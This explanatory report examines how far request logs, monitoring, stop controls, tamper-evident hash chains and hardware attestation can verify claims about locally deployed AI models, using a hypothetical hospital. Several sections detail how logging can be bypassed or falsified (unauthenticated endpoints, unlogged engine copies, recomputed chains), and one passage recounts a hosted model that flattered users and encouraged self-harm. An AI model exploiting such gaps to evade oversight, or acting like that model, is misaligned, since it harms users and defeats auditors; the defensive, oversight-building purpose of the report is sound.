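# What monitoring, logging and shutdown controls can verify about locally deployed AI models

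## Locally deployed models and what it means to verify a claim about them

An organisation deploys an AI model locally when it stores and runs the model on hardware it controls, instead of sending requests to a company that runs the model for it. That organisation, which also administers the machine, is the model's operator. Privacy is one reason to deploy locally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that local deployment suits places without a reliable internet connection and sensitive data that must stay on particular premises.

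The operator of a locally deployed model can log what it does, monitor it while it runs, and shut it down. Eventually someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer, a court or perhaps the operator's own board, will want to rely on the results. How much the controls can verify for them depends on what they want to know and how much they trust the operator.

### The parts of a local deployment

A model is stored as one or more files containing its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how it responds to any input. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse and colleagues point out, although people often call the models "open source". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger of its two open-weight models as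 having 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB download, small enough to run on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

The file needs an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and uses them to turn inputs into outputs. The engine handles text as tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text so far, the engine uses the weights to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The pick usually involves a random draw, so the same request can produce two different answers.

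The software around the engine includes the screen where staff type requests, the system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before every request), any filters, and any tools the operator has connected. A model with tools is an agent, meaning its outputs cause actions such as running code or sending messages. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a web browser and run Python code, though an operator can leave both off.

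*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes three layers that are easy to confuse: the trained model, the configured agent (with its prompt and permissions) and the running process. One set of weights can be used in many configurations, and one configuration can run as thousands of processes at once. So an operator who names the model has identified only one of the things that shaped a given output.

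For example, a hypothetical hospital runs one open-weight model on one server in its own building, and its staff use the model to draft letters. They send it 10,000 requests a day, and each draft is about 500 output tokens (the tokens that the model generates), or roughly 375 English words. The model therefore generates five million output tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a year. Nobody at the hospital can reread it all, because a single day's drafts would take 167 hours at one minute per letter.

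### What a hosted service has that a local one lacks

If the hospital used a hosted model instead, every request would go to the provider's machines, and the provider would normally keep its own log. According to *Your data*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. For a while, the hospital and the provider, which have different interests, would each hold a record of the same request. If someone at the hospital deleted an entry, the provider might still have its own record of the request.

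This second log is only a default. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from it, and a hospital with duties of confidentiality is the kind of customer that would apply. (OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that the company still retains images flagged as potential child sexual abuse material.) The bill would still provide a record of use, because hosted providers count the tokens in each request and charge for them, as Ansari (2026) describes in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models in use. An auditor who found three million output tokens in the hospital's log and five million on the provider's invoice would know that something was missing. An auditor could not make this comparison for a model running on the hospital's own server, which generates no invoice.

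A host can also intervene. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a developer hosting a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer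 of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable a safety tool that sits outside it, such as a filter. OpenAI says that it cannot add protections to its own model after release or revoke access, and that businesses will in some contexts need to build extra safeguards to match those of its hosted products. The hospital must therefore install any logging, filtering or shutdown controls itself, and it can also remove them.

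One advantage of local deployment is that the operator can check which model it has. A hospital that runs a model locally, for example, holds the weights itself. It can compute a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes), compare it with the hash of the published release, and keep the file fixed for years. A customer of a hosted service ordinarily has to take the provider's word for which model answered.

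### Logging, monitoring and stop controls

Logging means recording what happened for later use. For the hospital, a log entry might include the request, the draft, the time, the member of staff, the model's version and the settings of the random draw. An operator can make its log tamper-evident, which doesn't prevent later changes but ensures they leave a detectable trace. Operators keep logs to trace faults and settle disputes, and the EU AI Act requires logging for some systems.

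Monitoring here means that a person or a program examines a model's outputs as they appear and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The hospital might have a small program that flags any draft with a drug dose outside the normal range. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly, for any type of measurement of a system in operation. Their six categories range from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. They argue that tests before deployment cannot replace monitoring, because testers work in controlled settings and outputs vary even when the input does not.

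A stop control is any means of halting a model or cutting off its ability to act. The hospital's administrator can end the engine's process, disconnect the server from the network, or switch off the power. For a model that only drafts letters, ending the process is probably enough. For an agent, the operator may also have to withdraw passwords and find and stop jobs the agent has already started on other machines.

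These controls detect or prevent things, but a deployment that has all of them is not necessarily verified. Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy, and enforcement, which intervenes in what the system does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Combining the two, we can define verifying a claim as establishing it by evidence that does not rest only on the word of the party making it.

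Under this definition, one verifies specific claims, not a system as a whole. Evidence could support or refute the claim "This weights file produced every draft in the March log", but "Our AI is monitored" is too vague to verify until someone specifies what the monitoring would catch. A control can also work perfectly and verify nothing. The hospital's dose alarm might catch every dangerous draft for a year, but if only the hospital saw the alarms, an outsider would still have to take its word for it. A tamper-evident log might provide evidence beyond serious doubt that the model drafted a dangerous letter, yet do nothing to prevent it.

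### Four questions about a deployed model

*Which model ran?* The hospital may say it uses a particular published release, but its server could hold an older version, one that a contractor has trained further, or another model entirely. A model's documentation does not prove which one is running. Otsuka and colleagues describe a model card, the developer's summary of a model's training, intended use and test results, as a disclosure that offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description. Strictly, an answer should also cover the engine and the system prompt, since the same weights will produce different letters under different instructions.

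*Is the record complete and unaltered?* A record has been altered if someone changed or removed an entry after the engine wrote it. It is incomplete if the engine never wrote some entries, for instance because a second copy of the model was running on the same server with logging turned off. Protection against alteration does not help much with incompleteness, because it only covers entries that were written.

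*What did the model do?* Even a complete and genuine log of a model's text does not fully show the text's effects. The hospital's log contains drafts, but a patient receives whatever the clinician sent after editing. The gap is larger with an agent, because the log may show a command whose consequences are on another organisation's computer.

*What would the model do in circumstances not yet seen?* This question concerns the model's disposition. It differs in kind from the questions about identity, record and conduct, which concern past events and so have factual answers even if nobody kept the evidence. Logs cannot record events that have not happened, but past behaviour does bear on future behaviour, and it is worth working out how far.

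Suppose staff had somehow checked all 3.65 million letters in a year and found no dangerous one. If each request carries the same small, independent chance *p* of a dangerous draft, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which for the hospital is about 0.8 in a million. The hospital could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below that figure, which is strong reassurance for routine letters. But the calculation assumes that next year's requests resemble last year's, and the question about disposition is mostly about cases where they do not, such as a new clinic with unfamiliar patients, a changed prompt, a newly connected tool, or a hidden trigger (an input pattern that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise never shows). The 3.65 million letters might be very informative about these cases or close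 to useless, and staff cannot determine which from the count alone. Knowing exactly which model ran would not settle this either because, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

### Who is asking

Evidence that satisfies one person can be nearly worthless to another. The hospital's technical team, checking its own system, mainly worries about mistakes such as a wrong file, a crashed logger or a careless update. It may also worry about an intruder or a dishonest employee. It doesn't have to worry that the hospital as a whole is lying to it, so it can answer most of its questions about the past from an ordinary log with sensible access rules.

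An auditor is anyone outside the operating team, including a regulator, who must judge a claim about the model. Some auditors trust the operator, so they accept that the log is genuine and ask whether it supports the hospital's conclusion. Others do not trust the operator, or their role does not allow them to. An investigator looking into a patient's death, for example, has to allow for the possibility that the hospital swapped the model, deleted entries or ran an unlogged copy, even if the investigator thinks this unlikely. Ansari lists deployers who lie about their model's identity among the adversaries that a governance system has to consider.

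Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit based on this difference in trust. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. One level up, they gather most of the evidence themselves over several months but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. They aim to rule out deception by a well-resourced company only at the top level, where they use measures such as tamper-evident logging, unannounced inspections and hardware attestation (signed statements from a hardware component about what software a machine has loaded). Brundage and colleagues judge the upper two levels not yet feasible and guess that such audits would cost several million dollars a year. Their paper covers companies that develop closed frontier models, and they say that only part of their scheme applies to open weights. The distinction between an audit that can find errors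 and one that can find lies applies equally to a hospital.

The distrustful auditor has the hardest task when the operator owns the machine, because a server's administrator can change nearly everything on it, including the weights, the engine, the log, the clock that dates the log, and usually the secret key that signs it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that a signature proves that a record came from whoever holds the key, but not what software was running when the record was made. He compares an operator's signed log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and contrasts it with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The recorder is better evidence because nobody has to assume that the crew is honest.

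To satisfy a distrustful auditor, at least some of the evidence must come from a source the operator cannot rewrite, such as a chip with its own signing key, a copy of the record lodged with someone else at the time, or a calculation the auditor can repeat. Each of these relies on its own assumptions. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation still requires trust, since the auditor must now trust the hardware's maker and whoever evaluates its attestations. An honest hospital also has reason to want such evidence, because an investigator who has only an ordinary log cannot tell it apart from a dishonest one.

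## The request log of a self-hosted model

The hospital's first source of evidence about its model is the request log, a file in which software records each request. These logs often contain less than people assume, partly because many programs leave the most useful parts switched off.

### What the software writes by default

vLLM is an open-source inference engine for servers. By default it keeps a web-server access log, with a line for each call, but it doesn't log the requests themselves. According to vLLM's reference for its launch command, the operator has to switch on request logging and then separately switch on the logging of outputs. Even then, the normal level of detail covers only a request's ID and settings. The prompt appears only at the more verbose debug level, as a help text in vLLM's source code explains, and the operator can cap how many characters of it the log prints.

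These defaults can change between versions. An earlier release of vLLM logged requests unless the operator turned logging off. In the forum thread *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2*, a user found that request lines no longer appeared after an upgrade. A changed default seems the likelier explanation, though a reply suggested that the server might be stuck. In another thread, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a user had switched on every logging option and still saw no prompts. The user reported setting a variable named VLLM_LOG_LEVEL, but NVIDIA's *Logging Reference* calls it VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL, so the wrong name may have been the only problem.

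Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, keeps a server log too. Ollama's *Troubleshooting* explains where to find the log and how to turn on debug messages. It doesn't list the fields of an entry or specify whether prompts appear, but an operator can find out by sending a test request and checking the log.

GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, lets customers connect their own models through a program called the AI Gateway. GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models* describes a file for prompts and responses that stays empty until an administrator turns on data collection. The same page later describes full logging as already enabled when the customer hosts everything, with the switch adding only debugging detail. The safest course is again to test what the system logs. Claris, the FileMaker software company, has a simpler rule. According to its *AI model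 server debug log*, the model server creates that log only if the administrator has chosen to log prompts and responses.

A hospital that installed one of these programs and kept the default settings could therefore have no record of any draft the model wrote. The hospital could truthfully say it keeps logs, but those logs might only list web requests.

### One entry, field by field

GitLab's documentation includes a sample request and response, in which a programmer's tool sends the model a fragment of Ruby code. The main fields are as follows.

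| Field | Value in the sample | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A fragment of Ruby code, from the role "user" | The text sent to the model, including markers that the software added |
| Model | mistral | The name of the model that the request asked for |
| Maximum tokens | 128 | The limit on the length of the answer |
| Temperature | 0.0 | The randomness of the draw; at zero the engine takes the most probable token |
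| API key | Anonymised | Which account sent the request |
| Call ID | A string of 36 characters | A unique label for this call |
| Created | 1728983827 | Seconds since the start of 1970: here, 09:17:07 UTC on 15 October 2024 |
| Content | Ruby code with an explanation | The text that the model generated |
| Finish reason | stop | Why the engine ended the answer |
| Usage | 69 input and 128 output tokens | The amount of text going in and coming out |
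| System fingerprint | None | An identifier for the configuration behind the answer, empty here |

An entry like this is good evidence on many ordinary questions. If a clinician at the hospital complained that the model had ignored half of a patient's notes, the technical team could check the message field to see whether the request included all of the notes.

Some log fields need careful reading. The finish reason "stop" normally means that the model completed its answer or produced one of the stop markers listed in the request. But the sample answer breaks off mid-sentence at exactly the 128 tokens that the request allowed, so the limit may have cut it short. The content field includes a false statement that two names in the original code were misspelled, but neither misspelling is in the sample request. The log may still be accurate, because the model did generate that statement.

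The sample also has no hash of the weights and no version number for the inference engine. It identifies the account but not the person using it, so if forty nurses share one account, the log cannot show which of them asked for a letter.

### Why a model's name does not identify its weights

The "mistral" in the sample is a label, since vLLM lets the operator serve a model under any name. vLLM puts that name in the model field of every response and in the server's performance metrics. Finding "mistral" in both the log and the metrics therefore doesn't confirm which model is running, because both values come from the same operator setting.

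A model's name may not identify the weights that are running, even if the operator is honest. If the operator doesn't specify a revision of the model, vLLM uses the publisher's default version, so two servers that the hospital installed six months apart could run different weights under the same name. Operators can also load an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes the main model's behaviour. vLLM's *Security* lists a web address on the server that updates the weights while the engine is running and requires no API key, even if the operator has set one.

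Ollama has a command that lists the models in memory, and Ollama's example shows a twelve-character ID beside the name. Logging this ID, or preferably a full hash of the weights file, would expose most accidental mix-ups. The log would still come from the operator's own software, so proving which weights ran requires something like hardware attestation.

### Requests that leave no entry

Software logs requests at a particular point on the path between the user and the model, so a request that reaches the model by another path won't appear in that log, however carefully the operator protects it.

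vLLM recommends placing a reverse proxy in front of the engine, meaning a program that receives requests, checks them and passes them on. The proxy is also a convenient place to keep the log. Suppose the hospital does this, and all 10,000 of its daily requests pass through the proxy. The engine behind it is still listening for requests of its own. Ollama, for instance, by default accepts requests from its own machine on port 11434, so anyone who can log in to the server can ask for a draft directly. The proxy's log would have no trace of it.

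Requiring a password for the engine gives only partial protection, because vLLM's API key covers only some of the addresses on its server. The /invocations address gives access to the same inference functions without a key, and vLLM's documentation describes it as "particularly concerning". An optional second interface, on a separate port, also has no authentication. The hospital can block these routes with a firewall, which would stop most staff and most intruders, but not the administrator who configures the firewall. The administrator could also start a second copy of the engine with logging off, or copy the weights to another computer.

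A simple test is to compare the proxy's log with the engine's access log. If the engine logged 10,050 calls on a day when the proxy logged 10,000, then 50 calls probably went around the proxy. Identifying those 50 may be harder. GitLab gives every request a correlation ID that appears in its own logs and the AI Gateway's but, according to GitLab, not in the model provider's. The technical team would therefore have to match entries by time and length. The comparison can't detect a second engine, which would have its own access log or none.

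A log entry can be incomplete. According to NVIDIA, when a user cancels a chat request or the request fails, its Dynamo software, which coordinates inference engines across several machines, keeps the request in its trace but omits the response. A clinician may have read 400 tokens of a letter on the screen before someone cancelled the request, and the trace would not include them.

### How OpenAI lost audit events without noticing

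A log can have gaps even when nobody bypasses it. In an incident report on its status page, OpenAI (2026) describes losing entries from the audit logs it provides to customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. These logs record administrative actions, such as creating a key or adding a user, not prompts.

In November 2025 OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked the correct value for a configuration variable it needed to publish audit events, so it dropped them. OpenAI's alerts missed this because an unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of the same path, and the company had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It learned of the problem when customers reported it on 19 February 2026, after the service had apparently been dropping events for about three months. Engineers deployed a fix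 in a little over two hours.

The loss affected eighteen types of event. OpenAI could reconstruct some entries from other databases, but it says the details of who performed each action, including the user and IP address, are lost because it had stored them nowhere else. For several types of update, it could recover only the latest change. A customer investigating a stolen key from that period might learn that someone had created the key but not who had created it.

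The remaining entries were all true and the gap required no tampering, so checking them for alterations would have found nothing wrong. The evidence of a gap came from people who could not find in the log something they knew they had done. OpenAI now suggests that affected customers consult their own records as a second source.

A local deployment can fail in the same way. NVIDIA warns that the operator must set one variable on every Dynamo process, because without it that process's logs never reach the central log store. If the hospital ran five processes and forgot to set it on one, it would still receive normal-looking entries from the other four.

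The hospital could sensibly copy OpenAI's remedies. The company now raises an error when publishing fails and watches for unexpected drops in each type of event. The hospital could also send the model a known test request every hour and check that it reaches the log, so someone would find out the same day if an entry went missing. The test covers only the route it takes, so the hospital would need one for each process.

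### Checking the log against processor time

The hospital has no invoice from a provider to compare with its log, but its model uses a processor whenever it generates text, and the hospital can measure that use.

Suppose the model runs on one graphics processor, and the technical team has measured it generating 2,000 tokens a second under a typical load. The log for one day contains 5 million output tokens, which should take 5,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, to generate. A meter shows that the processor was busy for 70 minutes, so about 28 minutes, or 1,700 seconds, are unexplained. At the same rate, that would be enough time to generate 3.4 million more tokens, or 6,800 letters of 500 tokens each.

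The gap does not prove that anyone generated 6,800 unlogged letters, because the processor also has to read the prompts. If each of the 10,000 requests contained 1,000 tokens of notes, and the processor could read 20,000 tokens a second, reading would take another 500 seconds and reduce the gap to 20 minutes. Cancelled drafts also use processor time, and some logs record no output for them. Loading the model can take time too. By default, Ollama unloads a model that has been idle for five minutes, so a quiet ward could trigger many reloads.

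The most important uncertainty is the speed. An inference engine generates more tokens per second when it handles many requests at once, because each pass through the weights can produce a token for every request. A rate the team measured on a busy morning will be too high for a quiet night. If the average over the day was 1,190 tokens a second, the logged tokens account for the full 70 minutes. So the gap shows that either the log or the estimate is wrong, and the technical team should first measure the speed again at several levels of load.

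A meter reading of 42 minutes would have been only partly reassuring. Even if the team knew the speed to within 5 per cent, that error would leave room for 250,000 unlogged tokens a day, or 500 letters. An engine can also add an unlogged request to a group it is already processing, which may barely increase the time the processor is busy. And the meter covers only the processor it is attached to. Ollama can run a model wholly or partly on a computer's main processor, or pass requests to models in the cloud, and a meter on the graphics processor would miss that work. It would also miss a copy of the weights running on a laptop.

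A distrustful auditor needs to know who controls the meter. If the reading comes from software on the same server, the administrator can change it as easily as the log. Someone with that access could instead add 6,800 invented entries to the log so that it matches the reading. An electricity meter that the administrator cannot reach would provide better evidence, though it would measure the processor's activity less precisely.

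The comparison is most useful for detecting large discrepancies. If a hospital logs 5 million tokens a day but its processor runs around the clock, the hospital would need to explain the difference, since 24 hours is enough time for nearly 173 million tokens.

### A hash chain on four records

Now suppose that an entry did reach the log. The next problem is showing that nobody changed it afterwards. The usual starting point is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. In symbols,

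hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the text of record i, H is a hash function that anyone can compute, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value.

For example, a log has four records, m₁ to m₄, each containing a draft letter. The server computes h₁ from h₀ and m₁, then h₂ from h₁ and m₂, and so on, storing each hash beside its record. After a patient has come to harm, someone changes a dose in the second record from 50 mg to 5 mg, producing m₂\*. An auditor checking the chain computes H(h₁ ‖ m₂\*) and gets a value different from the stored h₂, which reveals the change.

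The editor might notice this and replace h₂ with the new value, h₂\*. But the server computed h₃ from the old h₂, so the check now fails at the third record. To fix that, the editor must replace h₃, and then h₄.

| Record | Honest log | Someone edits record 2 | The same person recomputes the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁, h₁ | m₁, h₁: passes | m₁, h₁: passes |
| 2 | m₂, h₂ | m₂\*, h₂: fails | m₂\*, h₂\*: passes |
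| 3 | m₃, h₃ | m₃, h₃: passes | m₃, h₃\*: passes |
| 4 | m₄, h₄ | m₄, h₄: passes | m₄, h₄\*: passes |

The last column shows the weakness of a plain hash chain. Anyone with permission to write to the file can falsify the history and recompute the chain so that it is consistent, without needing a secret. An ordinary computer could do this for a year of the hospital's entries, 3.65 million in all, in minutes. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If someone removes record 4 and its hash, the first three records still pass every check.

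A hash chain therefore helps detect accidental damage and tampering by people who can edit some entries but not all the hashes. It does little to detect tampering by the server's administrator.

### Outside copies, evolving keys and Merkle trees

The simplest improvement is to give someone outside the hospital a copy of the latest hash, which is often called anchoring. If a regulator holds h₄, the editor can still rewrite the log, but the new chain will end in h₄\*, which won't match. The regulator needs to store only one value, typically 32 bytes, and doesn't need to see any letters.

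An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If the hospital sends a hash every midnight and a harmful letter goes out at ten in the morning, the administrator has fourteen hours to rewrite that entry undetected. With hourly anchors, the administrator has at most an hour. The regulator must also record when each hash arrived and refuse to replace it, or the administrator could submit a hash of the rewritten log.

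Another approach is to protect the chain with secret keys that the server deletes after use. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes such a scheme for a computer that an attacker may later take over. Before logging begins, the computer shares a starting key, A₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For the first entry, it computes the chain's hash and then a tag from that hash and A₁. Only someone who has the key can compute the right tag. The computer then hashes A₁ to get the next key, A₂, and permanently destroys A₁. It repeats this after every entry.

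Hashing cannot be reversed. An intruder who takes over after the fourth entry finds A₅ and can use it to compute A₆ and A₇, but not A₂, so the intruder cannot produce a valid tag for an edited version of record 2. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. The intruder can also delete entries, which Schneier and Kelsey say cryptography cannot prevent. The trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. Special opening and closing entries stop anyone from passing off a shortened log as a complete one.

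This protects the hospital well against an intruder who breaks in and tries to alter earlier entries. It protects an auditor less well against the hospital, because it relies on the server having destroyed its old keys. An administrator could save A₁ on the first day and later use it to forge any entry. Whoever runs the trusted machine also has A₁ and could do the same, so the hospital should not run that machine if the log is meant to convince outsiders.

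Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several computers record one another's latest hashes. If the hospital's server exchanged hashes every hour with servers at two other hospitals, a rewritten log from last week would no longer match the hashes in their logs, and the administrator would need accomplices at both hospitals to hide the change.

Hash chains can also require the hospital to disclose many records to prove something about one. To show an investigator that record 1 belongs to a chain whose latest hash the regulator holds, the hospital has to supply every later record, because each one goes into the calculation. Those records could include a million patients' letters. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

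With four records, the server hashes each one, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two values into a single value, the root. To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the hospital supplies record 2, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The investigator can compute the root from these and compare it with the regulator's copy. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

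A Merkle tree makes an outside copy of the log much easier to use but does not replace it, because the tree's root must still be stored where the administrator cannot change it. A proof that one request is in the log also does not show that every request was logged.

### What no integrity scheme can protect

All of these methods protect only entries written before the machine was compromised. Schneier and Kelsey point out that once attackers control the machine, they can make it log whatever they want, and no security measure can prevent this. The attackers can let the log continue normally while they do something else, without deleting anything. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that they might even stage a fake attack in the log hours after the real one, so that investigators date the break-in too late and trust entries written after it.

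An operator who intends to deceive from the beginning can falsify the log from the first entry, because they control the machine. If the hospital's software wrote "50 mg" to a patient's letter and "5 mg" to the log, the hash chain would preserve the false dose just as it would a true one. The regulator's copy of the hash would later prove only that the hospital had logged "5 mg" at the time. This has some value, because the hospital could not later claim to have logged a different dose, and the letter may still exist as evidence against the entry.

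An outside hash can show that the log was not rewritten after a certain date. An auditor still needs other evidence of the event, such as the patient's copy of the letter, to rule out an entry that was false when it was written.

### Separate logging devices

Even on an uncompromised machine, the operating system holds new log records in memory for a short time before saving them, and an attacker who gains full control during that time can erase them. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar call this period the tamper window. They measured it for system-call logs, which record what every program on a computer asks the operating system to do.

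Mishra and Sekar timed the three fastest of fifteen recent methods for gaining full control of a Linux computer. Each took between 8 and 15 milliseconds to gain control and shut down the logging program. On a busy machine, two widely available loggers, auditd and Sysdig, left new records open to tampering for one to ten seconds, long enough for an attacker using any of the three methods to erase the record of the attack.

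System-call logs can fill some of the gaps in the hospital's request log. If a contractor started a second copy of the inference engine, the request log would have no entry, but the system-call log could show the new program starting and opening the weights file.

Moving log entries quickly to another machine shortens the window in which someone can alter them. HardLog, an earlier research system that Mishra and Sekar describe, sends entries to a dedicated device that can add entries but not alter them, and aims for a window of 15 milliseconds for most events. It requires special hardware and a modified operating system. Mishra and Sekar's own system, WinSeal, runs on ordinary Linux and sends entries over the network to a locked-down server. Its window averaged 0.7 to 5 milliseconds and always stayed below 10. WinSeal slowed their test programs by 9.5 per cent, or 15 per cent with tamper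 detection.

Speed had been a serious obstacle. Two older systems that attach a cryptographic tag to every entry made the tests run six to ten times slower on average on one processor core, and the slowdown grew with more cores. The papers introducing those systems had reported overheads of around 10 per cent, and Mishra and Sekar could reproduce such figures with those papers' lighter workloads.

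These overheads come from logging tens or hundreds of thousands of events a second. The hospital's request log averages about one entry every nine seconds, so the hospital could easily send each entry to a separate machine and wait for confirmation before showing the draft to anyone. Deciding what to do if that machine stops responding is harder. The hospital can stop drafting letters until someone repairs it, which guarantees a complete log but disrupts the clinic, or it can keep drafting and accept a gap in the log.

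An operator who has an unreliable network, or who wants a record that nobody can rewrite remotely, can use older methods such as write-once disks and paper printouts, which Schneier and Kelsey mention. A small printer could print the latest hash every hour, and someone could put the paper in a safe.

A separate device still records only what reaches it, so it misses requests that bypass the logging point. Who owns the device also matters, because Mishra and Sekar assume that the attacker cannot reach the remote server. If the attacker is an outsider, a locked room at the hospital may be enough. But if an auditor is worried about the hospital itself, the device has to belong to someone else, who will then receive a stream of patient data.

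### The privacy cost of full prompts

A log of every prompt and draft is the most useful kind for an investigation. At the hospital, such a log also duplicates a large part of the medical records and grows by 10,000 requests a day. The people who can read it are likely to be computer administrators rather than clinicians, and an intruder who stole it would have that patient information without breaking into the records system.

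GitLab's ordinary application logs record the type of request, its destination and whether it succeeded, but replace the content with the word "FILTERED". When GitLab runs the gateway for a customer, it keeps no detailed logs there, even if the customer has turned on data collection. The filter removes only particular fields. In one of GitLab's examples, it removes the code before and after the cursor but leaves the file name. If a hospital named its files after patients, those names would appear in the logs even with the filter working as designed.

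Filtering also removes much of what an investigator would want. A log of times and token counts can be used for the processor-time check, but it doesn't show what the model wrote, and nobody can re-run a request without its text.

As a compromise, the hospital can log a hash of each prompt and draft, and keep the text only in the patient's record. If a letter is disputed, an investigator can hash the original draft and compare the result with the log. The hospital should add a random value to each text before hashing and store that value with the original, because otherwise someone could guess short or predictable texts and check them against the log. The text cannot be recovered from its hash, so this approach fails if the original is lost, or if a clinician edited the draft and nobody saved the first version.

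Encryption is more flexible. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the computer encrypts each entry with a separate key and the chain covers the encrypted text, so an auditor can check the whole log without being able to read it. The trusted machine can release keys for particular entries or types of entry. For example, the hospital could let a technical auditor read the settings and token counts of every request, and give an investigator the text of one patient's letters. An intruder who took over the server could not read the earlier entries.

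Patients may also have a right to have their data deleted, or the hospital may delete text after a set time, subject to any legal minimum. Removing an entry from a hash chain would look the same as tampering. If the hospital encrypted each text with a separate random key, it could destroy the key instead. The chain would still pass every check, but nobody, including an investigator, could read the text.

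## Hardware attestation of the machine and the model

Sokolov points out that a signed log does not show what software was running, so it could look just as valid if someone had swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. Hardware attestation addresses this gap by keeping the signing key in a chip, where the hospital's administrator cannot read or copy it. The chip's signed statement covers only what the chip has received, so its value depends on how measurements get there.

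### Measured start-up

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds secret keys and a set of registers, each storing one short value. When the server starts, its built-in firmware measures the boot loader (computes its hash) before running it. The boot loader then measures the core of the operating system before running that, and so on. Each stage writes the next stage's hash to a log and sends it to the chip. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe this procedure for routers and similar equipment, but it works the same way on a server.

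The chip does not store these hashes one by one. It combines each with what the register already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

This is the formula of a hash chain, but the administrator cannot overwrite the result. The chip has no command that sets a start-up register to a chosen value, and only a restart clears the register. *Platform Configuration Registers*, by Arthur and Challener, explains that nobody can remove a recorded measurement because the update is a one-way hash.

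Suppose the hospital's administrator installs an altered operating system that hides some requests from the log. The boot loader measures this system before running it, so its hash is already in the register when it starts. The altered system can then edit the start-up log to show the hash of the proper system, and it can send the chip further measurements. But to set the register to the value the proper system would have produced, it would need an input that hashes to one particular result, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. An auditor who recomputes the register from the edited log will get a value that differs from the chip's.

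No earlier code exists to measure the first piece of code that runs, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer's word about it. Fedorkow and colleagues note that if the first measurement is untrustworthy, the whole chain of measurements is in question.

### The quote and the challenge

To learn what the registers hold, the auditor requests a quote, a signed statement from the chip. According to *TPM2 Quote*, the quote contains a hash of the selected registers, a clock reading, counts of the chip's restarts, the firmware version, and a field for data supplied by the requester.

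The auditor puts a fresh random number, called a nonce, in that last field. Because nobody could have predicted the number, the chip must have signed the quote after the auditor chose it, so the hospital cannot submit a quote it saved last month. However, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a nonce gives no indication of how long before the signature the measurements were taken. A quote signed this morning may describe a start-up in March. If the restart counts and the registers are the same in two quotes a week apart, the server did not restart into different software during that week.

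Restarting clears the registers, so an investigator who arrives in June cannot use the chip to find out what the server was running in March. Someone, preferably outside the hospital, has to request quotes regularly and keep them.

### Who checks the evidence

The architecture in RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, divides the work among several roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the hospital's server. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision.

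If a patient died, for example, the investigator might be the relying party, and a laboratory working for the regulator might be the verifier. The laboratory would need an endorsement from the chip's manufacturer, typically a certificate that a certain public key belongs to a genuine chip. It would also need reference values from the software's publisher, which are the hashes that an unmodified system should produce.

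Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to fill any combination of these roles. If the hospital ran the verifier, however, the investigator would be relying on the hospital's assessment of its own server. In Sokolov's view, the separation between verifier and relying party is the property that an operator's own records lack.

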